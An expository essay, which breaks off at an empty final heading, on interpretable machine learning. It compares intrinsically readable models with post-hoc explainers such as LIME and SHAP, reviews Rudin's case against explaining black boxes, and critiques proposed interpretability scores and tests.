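# Measuring what post-hoc explanation tools add to intrinsically interpretable machine learning models

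## Interpretable models, post-hoc explainers and the comparisons between them

Interpretable machine learning is the study of whether people can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. A model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to data. It takes recorded facts about a case, called features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the words of an email, and returns an output such as a price, a probability or a yes-or-no label. Some models are small enough for a person to trace how the function produced an output. Researchers have built post-hoc explainers for models that are far too large for this. These are separate tools that explain a finished model without changing it.

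The demand for explanations is partly legal. Lenders in the United States must state their principal reasons for turning down an applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to let explainers supply those reasons when the lender uses a black box, a model whose workings nobody can follow by inspection. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) found no agreed definition of interpretability, and many authors treat it as a synonym of explainability. Users can also run an explainer on a model that is already readable, which is part of why it is hard to say how much a tool contributes.

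### Which models people can read

The linear model is the simplest. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

$$y = a_0 + k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + \dots + k_nx_n$$

The sign of a coefficient shows whether a higher value of the feature raises or lowers the prediction, and its size shows by how much per unit. But Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that when two features are correlated, as height and weight are, their coefficients no longer show what each one contributes.

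A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the features. The answers lead from the root to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, read from the top until one fits. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe a stricter version, the falling rule list, in which the predicted risk drops with each rule, so a doctor reading from the top identifies the patients at highest risk first. Scoring systems, common in medicine and criminal justice, are linear models with so few whole-number points that people can memorise them.

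A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve in place of a single coefficient and adds up the heights of the curves:

$$g(y) = s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_p(x_p)$$

Here $g$ is a fixed function that converts between the scale of the output and the scale of the sum. Each curve depends on only one feature, so a reader can plot the curves one at a time. Some GAMs add terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps.

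Boosted trees and neural networks do not allow this. Boosting fits many small trees in sequence, each to the errors that the earlier trees left, and adds up their outputs. A person could read any one tree, but *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) calls the whole ensemble "typically inscrutable to humans". A neural network passes its input through layers of multiplication by learned weights, with a non-linear step between layers, and a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. A model can also be inscrutable because its formula is secret. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which favours replacing black boxes over explaining them, counts proprietary formulas as black boxes too. One of its examples is COMPAS, a score that influences bail and sentencing decisions across the United States and whose formula nobody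 outside the company that makes it knows.

By convention, linear models, trees, rule lists and GAMs are intrinsically interpretable, and boosted trees and neural networks are black boxes. The convention holds only at modest sizes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that a linear model with very many features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that a tree can be large yet quick to use. A full tree twenty questions deep has over a million leaves, but each prediction takes only twenty answers, so someone could easily trace one case without understanding the whole tree. The benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's output for a given input.

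A model from a family usually considered opaque can also be interpretable. Molnar (2025) remarks in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that boosted trees with only one split each add up to something like a GAM. The term "interpretable" therefore fits a particular trained model better than a family of models.

### How LIME and SHAP work

The two best-known explainers produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Both are model-agnostic, meaning they only need to run the model on new inputs and don't need access to its internals.

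Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. Molnar's chapter *LIME* gives the example of a decision tree, too deep to read, that filters spam from YouTube comments. The tree assigns a 0.99 probability of spam to the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)".

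LIME first turns the comment into seven on-off switches, one for each word or symbol. It makes variants by switching some off at random and runs the filter on each one. The probability stays at 0.99 without "Christmas" but falls to 0.17 without "For" and "channel!". LIME then weights each variant by its closeness to the original, measured here as the share of words that remain, so a variant missing one of the seven words gets a weight of 0.86 and a variant missing two gets 0.71. Using these weights, it fits a small linear model that predicts the filter's outputs from the switches. The model's coefficients are the explanation, with 6.18 for "channel!" and zero for "visit" and the smiley.

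In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $z$ is a variant of the input $x$, $z'$ is the same variant written as switches, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its closeness weight. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and in practice it is a cap on the number of features the explanation may use. For images, LIME switches patches of similar pixels on and off. For tables of numbers, it draws new values for each feature from a normal distribution, and then somebody has to settle how near is near. The Python version has a default width for the neighbourhood, 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, for which Molnar can find no justification. He shows a model with a single feature where a change of width reverses the explanation.

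SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) builds on the game theory problem of dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players and the gap between the model's prediction for a given case and its average prediction as the payout.

Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of an apartment that a model prices at €300,000, when its average prediction is €310,000. An attribution might assign €30,000 to the nearby park, €10,000 to the floor area, nothing to the second-floor location and −€50,000 to the ban on cats, which add up to the −€10,000 difference between the two predictions.

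To find the figure for the cat ban, SHAP considers every coalition, or subset, of the other three features, eight in all counting the empty one. For each coalition it compares the expected prediction with the cat ban included and without it. Features outside the coalition take values from other apartments in the data. One such draw might put the price at €310,000 with the ban and €320,000 without, a contribution of minus €10,000. SHAP repeats the draws, averages them, and then combines the results for all coalitions:

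$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $p$ features, $S$ is a coalition without feature $j$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. If the features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that the features added before $j$ are exactly those in $S$. With four features, it is 1/4 for the empty coalition, 1/12 for each of the three single features and each of the three pairs, and 1/4 for all three together, which adds up to 1.

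Averaging over orders matters when features interact. For example, a hypothetical model might add €100 to a flat's price only if the flat has both a lift and a balcony. In any single order, the feature that enters second gets the whole €100. Averaging over both orders gives each feature €50. In a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference, and the SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average.

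Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution with three properties they thought desirable: the attributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that its contribution grows or stays the same. Thirty features form more than a billion coalitions, so software samples them or uses Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, a regression like LIME's, weighted so that its coefficients estimate Shapley values. Users can misread the result. A positive SHAP value for floor area means that this flat's area, compared with the areas in the reference data, raised its prediction. It does not mean that a larger flat would get a higher prediction.

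Other explainers include partial dependence plots, which show how the model's average prediction changes as one feature moves through its range, with the other features averaged over the data. A saliency map colours the pixels of an image by how much each contributed to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as the extra income that would have got an applicant the loan. A nearest-example explanation shows stored cases that resemble the new one. These examples are the complete reason for the prediction of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the most common label among the most similar stored cases, but they are only an analogy for how a neural network reached its prediction.

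### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

An explanation of any form can persuade people while misdescribing the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model does. Some papers call faithfulness "fidelity". In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

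Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even better performance by users does not prove that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the highlighted words, reject the highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold interpretable models to the same tests, since in their view "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs verifying.

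Tests that don't involve people also have problems. Suppose a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word alone is enough for a model to predict a bad rating. An explanation that picks out "awful" passes a sufficiency test, because that word alone preserves the prediction, but fails a comprehensiveness test, because deleting it doesn't change the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

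Understanding a model is also different from making good decisions with it. Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict the model's output, which they call forward simulation. They test decisions by asking people for the right answer about the world, such as whether a patient is ill, so a good user has to overrule the model when it is wrong. People can predict every output of a bad model and still repeat its mistakes, or decide well by deferring to an accurate model they don't understand. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework with examples from medical imaging, accordingly scores usefulness for the clinical task separately from both plausibility and fidelity. For example, an explanation of a breast-density rating has to point to the dense tissue to be useful to the radiologist.

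### Four cases

Suppose an experimenter measures the share of a model's outputs that users predict correctly. The experimenter tests a simple model and a black box, each with and without an explanation tool, which makes four cases. In "simple model alone", people see the model's tree, rules or curves. In "black box alone", which experimenters call the AI-only condition, people see the model's predictions but no explanation. The percentages below are invented.

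| | Alone | With the tool | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Black box | 55 | 75 | 20 |

The marginal gain is the difference in the measure with and without the tool, all else equal. It is four times as large for the black box as for the simple model. With the tool, users predict the black box's output correctly 75 per cent of the time, up from a rate only slightly better than chance if the outputs are evenly split between yes and no. The tool's makers could fairly call that a success, but users predict the simple model better without any tool, at 80 per cent.

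How much the tool adds is therefore a different question from which system to choose. An experimenter measures the tool's gain by holding the model fixed and comparing results along a row. A buyer choosing a system compares the levels in different rows, which the gain alone does not determine. If users had started at 65 per cent with the black box, the same gain of 20 points would have taken them to 85, ahead of the simple model alone. The starting point also limits the gain, because a tool can add at most 20 points to a model that people already predict 80 per cent of the time. A hospital bound by contract to a vendor's black box can only decide whether to switch the explanations on, so it needs to know the 20-point gain. A hospital that has yet to commission a model can choose among all four cases, so it needs to compare their levels.

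Real studies tend to cover part of the table. The experiment in *CoAX* (2026) was designed to measure the gain from explanations. Its 335 participants predicted an AI model's decisions on wine quality, income or forest cover. Two groups did so both with and without explanations, and a third group never saw any. The user study in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022) instead compares systems. Users reached a mean accuracy of 0.71 with an interpretable model that includes interactions between features, 0.67 with a linear model and 0.65 with a neural network explained by LIME. Users did better with the interpretable models, but this doesn't show what LIME added, because the neural network differs from those models in more than having an explanation tool.

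The choice of system should also depend on the model's accuracy, which the invented table leaves out. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures this with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917, a GAM trained on the same task 0.900, and a predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations 0.895. The paper cautiously interprets this as favoring the explained black box, which is more accurate than the GAM and has explanations that carry nearly as much information about the task as the GAM does. However, the comparison involved no people. A loan officer with a minute to spare cannot use every number in an explanation, as a predictor can, so a buyer would still need to find out how well staff understand each system before deciding whether 0.017 of AUC justifies using a model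 they cannot read.

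## The view that interpretability is a property of the model alone

Some researchers hold that a model is interpretable only if people can understand it by reading the model itself, so nothing that an explainer adds later counts. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) defines the interpretability of a predictor (a single trained model) as the degree to which a given person can understand how it reaches its decisions "simply and only by considering the predictor in itself". This means knowing what each parameter and feature does and how they interact to produce a prediction, which is easier when the predictor uses few features and most of its parameters are zero.

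The definition excludes tools, but it still depends on the reader. Leblanc calls the person who assesses a predictor the judge, and treats the assessment as an opinion, so two judges can disagree. A formula that uses Newton's laws may be clear to an engineer and meaningless to a hospital manager. "The model alone" therefore means a model and a reader with no other aid. Leblanc does not think such a reader learns everything worth knowing, and argues for using explainers on simple models too.

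Plots are a borderline case. A plot of a GAM's curve for age shows the numbers that the model adds up, so someone who holds this view can accept it as a way of reading the model. A LIME explanation, however, comes from a second model with its own coefficients. In the invented table of four cases, a supporter of this view would compare only the two models' results without the tool.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

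The best-known argument for this view comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies it mainly to decisions such as bail and medical treatment, where mistakes do serious harm. The argument runs as follows:

1. If an explanation matched everything a black box computes, it would equal the black box, and users could keep the explanation and throw the black box away.
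2. If an explanation falls short of that, it is wrong about some cases, and users cannot be sure which.
3. For most high-stakes problems, someone can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.
4. People making such decisions should therefore use an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box.

The first premise follows from Rudin's use of "explanation" to mean a separate model that copies most of a black box's behaviour. A perfect copy that people could read would be an interpretable version of the original. But some explanations aren't copies of the model. For example, a counterfactual about a refused loan can be exactly true even though it couldn't replace the bank's model.

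Rudin argues that such counterfactuals are insufficient. The smallest change that would help may differ between applicants, and a counterfactual doesn't show how to weigh facts that the model never saw. She criticises saliency maps on similar grounds. In her example, a photograph of a dog gets nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so the map shows which part of the image the network uses but not how it uses it. Incompleteness is a less serious fault than inaccuracy, and how much it matters depends on what the user needs to know.

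For the second premise, Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. The explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and a user who can't tell which those are has no good reason to trust the rest. Even if the two models always made the same predictions, the explanation could be unfaithful, because it could reach them from different features. Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, the secret score that courts use in bail decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history in the data. A linear model could therefore have given race a coefficient to make up for nonlinear effects it couldn't fit, and COMPAS itself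 may not use race at all.

Rudin goes further and argues, less convincingly, that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either. Lipton observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. But past accuracy is a guide only while conditions stay the same, and one of Lipton's examples supports Rudin. A model assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor reading a short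 list of coefficients could have noticed that asthma had the wrong sign.

Some of Rudin's objections to black boxes would stand even if explanations were perfect. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If staff have a 1 per cent chance of mistyping each one, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which the judge has to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they could see it if they had the formula.

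### Whether accurate simple models exist

If simple models made many more mistakes, a court or hospital could do more harm by switching to one than by keeping a black box with imperfect explanations. The third premise therefore most needs evidence.

Rudin's main example is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

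An algorithm called CORELS found these rules. It searches for the rule list $f$ that solves

$$\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]\;+\;\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and the size is the number of rules. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of a rule. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a fourth rule gets in only if it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. Rudin remarks that checking every possible list could take a laptop until the end of the universe. CORELS relies on theorems that rule out most lists unseen, and it found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

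The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read the formula if the company published it. The three rules therefore matched a model that is secret but not necessarily complex.

Two of Rudin's other cases are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted defaults just as well, and an additive model by Rudin and her colleagues won a prize. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The large improvements came when the team read the models, found faults in the data and corrected them. Both cases come from Rudin's own projects,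 so they don't show how often other teams would succeed.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that a simple, accurate model exists. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best one known. Because data are finite, this set can contain many quite different models, and if it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. As evidence that the set is often large, she notes that neural networks, random forests and other very different algorithms frequently perform about equally on the same data. This makes simple, accurate models likely, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular problem.

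Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, claim that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate model that is also interpretable. They present a theorem on why simplicity helps with new data. Suppose an algorithm picks its model from a finite set $F$ after training on $n$ independent cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the set satisfies

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

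With 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.03 for a set of a million models and about 0.11 for a set of $10^{100}$. An algorithm that chooses among fewer models can therefore have a stronger guarantee on unseen cases. However, the theorem sets only an upper limit on the error, and a complex model may do much better than its limit.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* provides broader evidence by comparing 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. It includes no black boxes, so it can test the third premise only indirectly. In the 137 regression problems, where the task is to predict a number, the choice of method mattered a lot. Explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs fitted by boosting, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that predicts the outcome, performed best. Plain linear models came near the bottom. In the 79 yes-or-no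 classification problems, the methods' results overlapped so much that no stable ranking emerged, although boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes did poorly.

The classification results fit Rudin's claim that algorithms tend to perform about equally well on data with meaningful features. The regression results suggest that people who choose the most familiar readable model will often lose accuracy, but could recover some of it by using another model that is conventionally considered interpretable.

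In the benchmark, an algorithm that searches for optimal sparse decision trees produced much smaller trees than the standard method and predicted only slightly worse. Training took about a hundred times longer, which Rudin considers acceptable when the stakes are high. Symbolic regression did relatively worse as datasets grew, and its formulas stayed very small. Longer training did not help, so the researchers suspected that the method's strict bias toward short formulas reduced its accuracy by stopping it from capturing finer patterns.

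Direct comparisons with black boxes show small to moderate gaps in performance. In the AUC comparison described earlier, the black box led the GAM by 0.017. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compares models that predict the star rating of Amazon reviews from their text. The five ratings were equally common, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two models that used the same weighted word counts and of BERT, a large language model that others had already trained on product reviews.

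| Product category | Logistic regression | Small neural network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and accessories | 48.1 | 48.8 | 53.8 |
| Office products | 53.8 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| Automotive | 49.9 | 48.1 | 55.1 |
| Video games | 50.2 | 51.6 | 53.5 |

Logistic regression, a linear model for predicting categories, roughly tied with the small neural network. It trailed BERT by two to six points, though some of that gap must come from BERT's additional training data. The third premise therefore has reasonable support for tables of meaningful features, but less for text, where a large pre-trained model has knowledge that a simple model can't learn from the same reviews. Rudin makes her strongest claims about structured data. For images, she relies on neural networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. She reports that these are about as accurate as the black-box models they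 came from.

### Scores that look only at the model

If interpretability is a property of the model alone, researchers should be able to measure it without recruiting users, most simply by counting the model's parts. The 2026 benchmark counts the non-zero coefficients of linear models, treating anything smaller than $10^{-6}$ as zero, and the nodes of decision trees. It compares these counts only within a family, because nobody knows how many coefficients are as hard to read as ten nodes. Even within a family, a count is only a rough guide to difficulty. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* that 5,000 rules are clearly harder to simulate than 5, but that researchers know little about which kinds of complexity trouble people most.

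Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, combine size with two other quantities. Their score is a weighted sum of predictivity $P$, stability $S$ and simplicity $C$:

$$I=\alpha_1P+\alpha_2S+\alpha_3C,\qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3=1$$

Predictivity is one minus the ratio of the model's error to the error of a crude baseline, such as always predicting the average. To measure stability, Margot and Luta train the algorithm on two separate samples and compare the resulting rule sets, $R$ and $R'$, with the Dice-Sorensen index:

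$$S=\frac{2\,|R\cap R'|}{|R|+|R'|}$$

If each set has ten rules and six of them match, $S$ is 12/20, or 0.6. Two trees will almost never split a continuous feature at exactly the same value, so Margot and Luta first sort the split points into bins and count rules as matching if their bins match. To score an algorithm's simplicity, they add up the conditions in all its rules and divide the smallest total among the competing algorithms by this total. The simplest competitor scores 1, and one with twice as many conditions scores 0.5.

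They compared five algorithms on six regression datasets, with equal weights. On a dataset about computer performance, two of the five scored as follows:

| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

RuleFit, which can use up to 2,000 rules, was the most accurate of the five. SIRUS, which was designed for stability and used ten rules here, was the least accurate but still came first overall. If predictivity were weighted 0.8 and the other two criteria 0.1 each, RuleFit would win by 0.79 to 0.49. Margot and Luta leave the weights to the analyst and say choosing them well needs further work.

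Only the simplicity term measures what Leblanc's definition describes. An accurate rule list is no easier to read than an inaccurate one of the same length. Stability is a property of the algorithm, because measuring it requires comparing two rule sets and a single trained model has only one. Margot and Luta include it because it indicates how robust the algorithm is to noise, which may matter to a reader who wants to learn about the world from the rules. But a nurse who only applies the list can read it just as easily even if another sample would have produced a different one.

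The simplicity term has problems too. Margot and Luta acknowledge that a hundred rules with one condition each are rated as simple as one rule with a hundred conditions. A model's score also depends on its competitors. SIRUS scored 0.76 on a dataset about the age of shellfish, where it was the simplest algorithm. Adding a competitor with half as many conditions would lower SIRUS's score to about 0.60, even if its rules stayed the same.

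Gauriat, Pencolé and colleagues (2024), in *On a Method to Measure Supervised Multiclass Model’s Interpretability*, judge each rule by how many cases it covers and how often it is wrong, using two thresholds set by the person using the model. A rule that predicts some class must correctly cover at least a share $\tau$ of that class, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases it covers may belong to other classes. Their example is a tree that grades the wear of machine-tool spindles from vibration recordings. One rule covers 1,542 of the 1,560 recordings from worn-out spindles, and a second covers the other 18. Neither makes a mistake on the training data. If $\tau$ is above 1.2 per cent, the second rule fails, because in their view a rule for so few cases may reflect chance. But it has only four conditions, so a maintenance worker could read it easily. Like Margot and Luta's stability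 term, the threshold measures whether a rule is reliable more than whether people can understand it.

Atrey and colleagues designed a score that can compare different families of model. Twenty experts rated each type of model from 1 (most interpretable) to 5 (least) on three criteria: simplicity, transparency and explainability. The score combines their average ratings with the number of parameters:

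$$\text{score}(m)=\sum_{c}w_c\,\frac{R_{m,c}}{R_{\max,c}}+w_P\,\frac{P_m}{P_{\max}}$$

Here $R_{m,c}$ is the average rating of model $m$ on criterion $c$, $P_m$ is its number of parameters, and the denominators are the highest values among the models compared. Each criterion has a weight of 0.2 and the parameter count has 0.4. A higher score means a less interpretable model. For logistic regression and BERT the calculation is:

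| Component | Logistic regression | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.2 × 1.55/4.60 = 0.067 | 0.2 × 4.60/4.60 = 0.200 |
| Transparency | 0.2 × 1.70/4.40 = 0.077 | 0.2 × 4.40/4.40 = 0.200 |
| Explainability | 0.2 × 1.55/4.50 = 0.069 | 0.2 × 4.50/4.50 = 0.200 |
| Parameters | 0.4 × 3/183.7 million ≈ 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.400 |
| Score | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The paper reports 0.22 for logistic regression. Its figure for the neural network, 0.57, is also slightly above the formula's 0.54.

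The parameter count has the largest weight but barely affects any model's score except BERT's. The neural network has 67,845 parameters, which add about 0.0001 to its score because the formula divides them by BERT's 183.7 million. The differences among the other models therefore come almost entirely from the experts' opinions.

The parameter counts are also odd. Given the layer sizes in the paper, the neural network would have exactly 67,845 parameters if it had only two inputs, and the three parameters of logistic regression would match two coefficients and a constant. A model that uses word counts from reviews would normally have one input for each word in its vocabulary. With 10,000 words and five possible ratings, logistic regression would have about 50,000 coefficients, and its score would still round to 0.21.

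Atrey and colleagues score a system with several components by adding up the components' scores. They assign 0.35 to Naive Bayes and 0.75 to Word2Vec, which turns words into lists of numbers. The combination scores 1.10, so it counts as less interpretable than BERT, which scores 1.00. Someone could therefore improve a system's score by replacing several small components with one much larger model.

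Atrey and colleagues define explainability as how effectively people can justify the model's predictions. They don't say whether the experts were to imagine using LIME or SHAP, and they mention LIME only as an idea for future work. The ratings suggest that the experts gave little credit for tools. If they had given much credit, they should have rated black boxes better on explainability than on transparency. Instead, they rated both black boxes slightly worse on explainability, with 4.50 against 4.40 for BERT and 4.20 against 4.00 for the neural network (higher is worse). This is only indirect evidence, since each expert may have understood the question differently. Anyone who wants to add a tool's marginal gain to the overall score should first remove the explainability rating or ask the experts again with tools explicitly excluded, because otherwise the tool could count twice.

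### Lipton's objection and a proposed test

Lipton denied that linear models are intrinsically interpretable, and he had in mind models like a logistic regression over 10,000 words. He would call a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. At five seconds for each multiplication and addition, a sum of 10,000 terms takes nearly 14 hours. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that disagreement about it can span only a few orders of magnitude. This model would fail any plausible standard, even though it is linear.

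Lipton treats understanding a model one coefficient at a time as a separate kind of transparency, decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to make intuitive sense. He warns that coefficients can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who looks only at the vaccination coefficient could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines, and nobody can consider all the other features when there are thousands of them.

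This objection does little to weaken Rudin's argument, because she doesn't treat any family as interpretable at every size. She notes that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two, and the penalty in CORELS keeps its rule lists short. The objection is more serious for Atrey and colleagues' score, which gives logistic regression nearly the same number at any realistic size. It also means supporters of the model-alone view need a way to decide when a model is too large.

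In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) proposed a test for whether a model is inherently explainable. They draw the model as a network of operations, with arrows showing how numbers pass from one to the next, and divide it into parts. Each part needs a hypothesis about what it does, in words the intended audience understands, and evidence that the hypothesis is true. The evidence might be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and observing what changes. Further hypotheses, backed by evidence, must explain how the parts combine, level by level, up to the whole model. If the explanations cover every part and every combination, the model is inherently explainable. Merry and colleagues present this as a sufficient condition, so a model that fails may still be explainable in some other way.

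Their main example is a linear regression with 10,000 features. Explaining the parts is easy, since each one-unit increase in a feature adds its coefficient to the prediction. Explaining how the parts combine is harder. Saying that all 10,000 features add up is true but hardly helps the audience understand a prediction. If the features fall into meaningful groups, such as lab values and medications, someone could explain each group and then how the groups combine, but there may be no such groups if an automated process generated the features. This is why a regression with five features seems interpretable and one with 10,000 usually does not, even though the arithmetic is the same.

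Merry and colleagues then applied the test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The model has 12 predictors and three interactions between them. They wrote 12 explanations of individual predictors (for example, each extra year of age raises the risk by 7 to 8 per cent), four of groups of predictors, and one of the whole model. They intended the explanations for academics with experience of predictive models and did not test them on doctors or patients. They regard readers of the paper as the people who verify the result.

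The test is less objective than its formal structure suggests. Merry and colleagues concede that "all 10,000 features add up" is a formally valid account of how the parts combine. The large regression fails only because most audiences would find that account useless, which is the kind of intuitive judgement they wanted to replace. They are also more lenient with trees, for which they accept the statement that exactly one path fits any input. That is equally true of a tree with a million leaves.

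Their case against densely connected neural networks is also incomplete. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, which form about $10^{101}$ possible subsets. Merry and colleagues conclude that finding the meaningful parts is intractable. But an algorithm can sometimes search a huge number of candidates efficiently, as CORELS does for rule lists. The number of subsets therefore doesn't establish whether an efficient search for the meaningful parts of a dense network exists.

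Despite these weaknesses, the test improves on labelling whole families of models as interpretable, because anyone who claims that a model is interpretable must produce an explanation that others can check. It also gives post-hoc explainers a limited role. Merry and colleagues do not consider a list of feature attributions an explanation, since it contains no hypothesis about what the model does, but they accept it as evidence for one. Under their test, a reader may use tools to establish what each part of a model does, provided that the resulting explanation accounts for the whole model.

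## The view that the model must be judged together with its explanation tools

Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that even a linear regression or a decision tree needs some explanation to connect its internal state to a user's understanding. For a linear model, the explanation consists of the coefficients, what they mean and how they interact. On this view, measuring interpretability always means measuring an explanation, whether it comes from the model's own parameters or from a tool such as LIME.

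A formula can certainly mislead someone who reads it without help. Rousseeuw (2025), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, predicts a car's horsepower as follows:

$$\text{hp} = 2.466\times\text{top speed} - 13.13\times\text{length} + 0.063\times\text{displacement} - 206.9$$

Top speed is in miles per hour, length in metres and engine displacement in cubic centimetres. Length has by far the largest coefficient but matters least, because cars differ in length by only a metre or so and in displacement by thousands of cubic centimetres. Across the cars in the data, the displacement term has a standard deviation of 92 horsepower, the top speed term 68 and the length term 6. Nobody could work out these figures from the formula alone, because it doesn't include how much the features vary.

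Pinto and Paquette argue that a useful explanation must be faithful to the model and intelligible to its audience. They also make plausibility a precondition of intelligibility, which seems too strict. A doctor who noticed that asthma had the wrong sign in Lipton's pneumonia example would understand the coefficient but find it implausible.

A supporter of the model-alone view can grant that people need to know what a coefficient means, but learning to read a formula is different from consulting a second model that may misdescribe the first. Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, since it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. Pinto and Paquette also prefer readable models in practice. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (2025), they built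 a neural network that detects students who cheat a tutoring program, for example by guessing until they hit the right answer. The network's only learned parameters are patterns of up to three consecutive actions, and it flags a student whose actions match a pattern exactly. They chose this design because they doubted that post-hoc explanations would be faithful. Someone can therefore judge all models by their explanations and still want the explanations to come from the model itself.

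### What SHAP adds to a linear model

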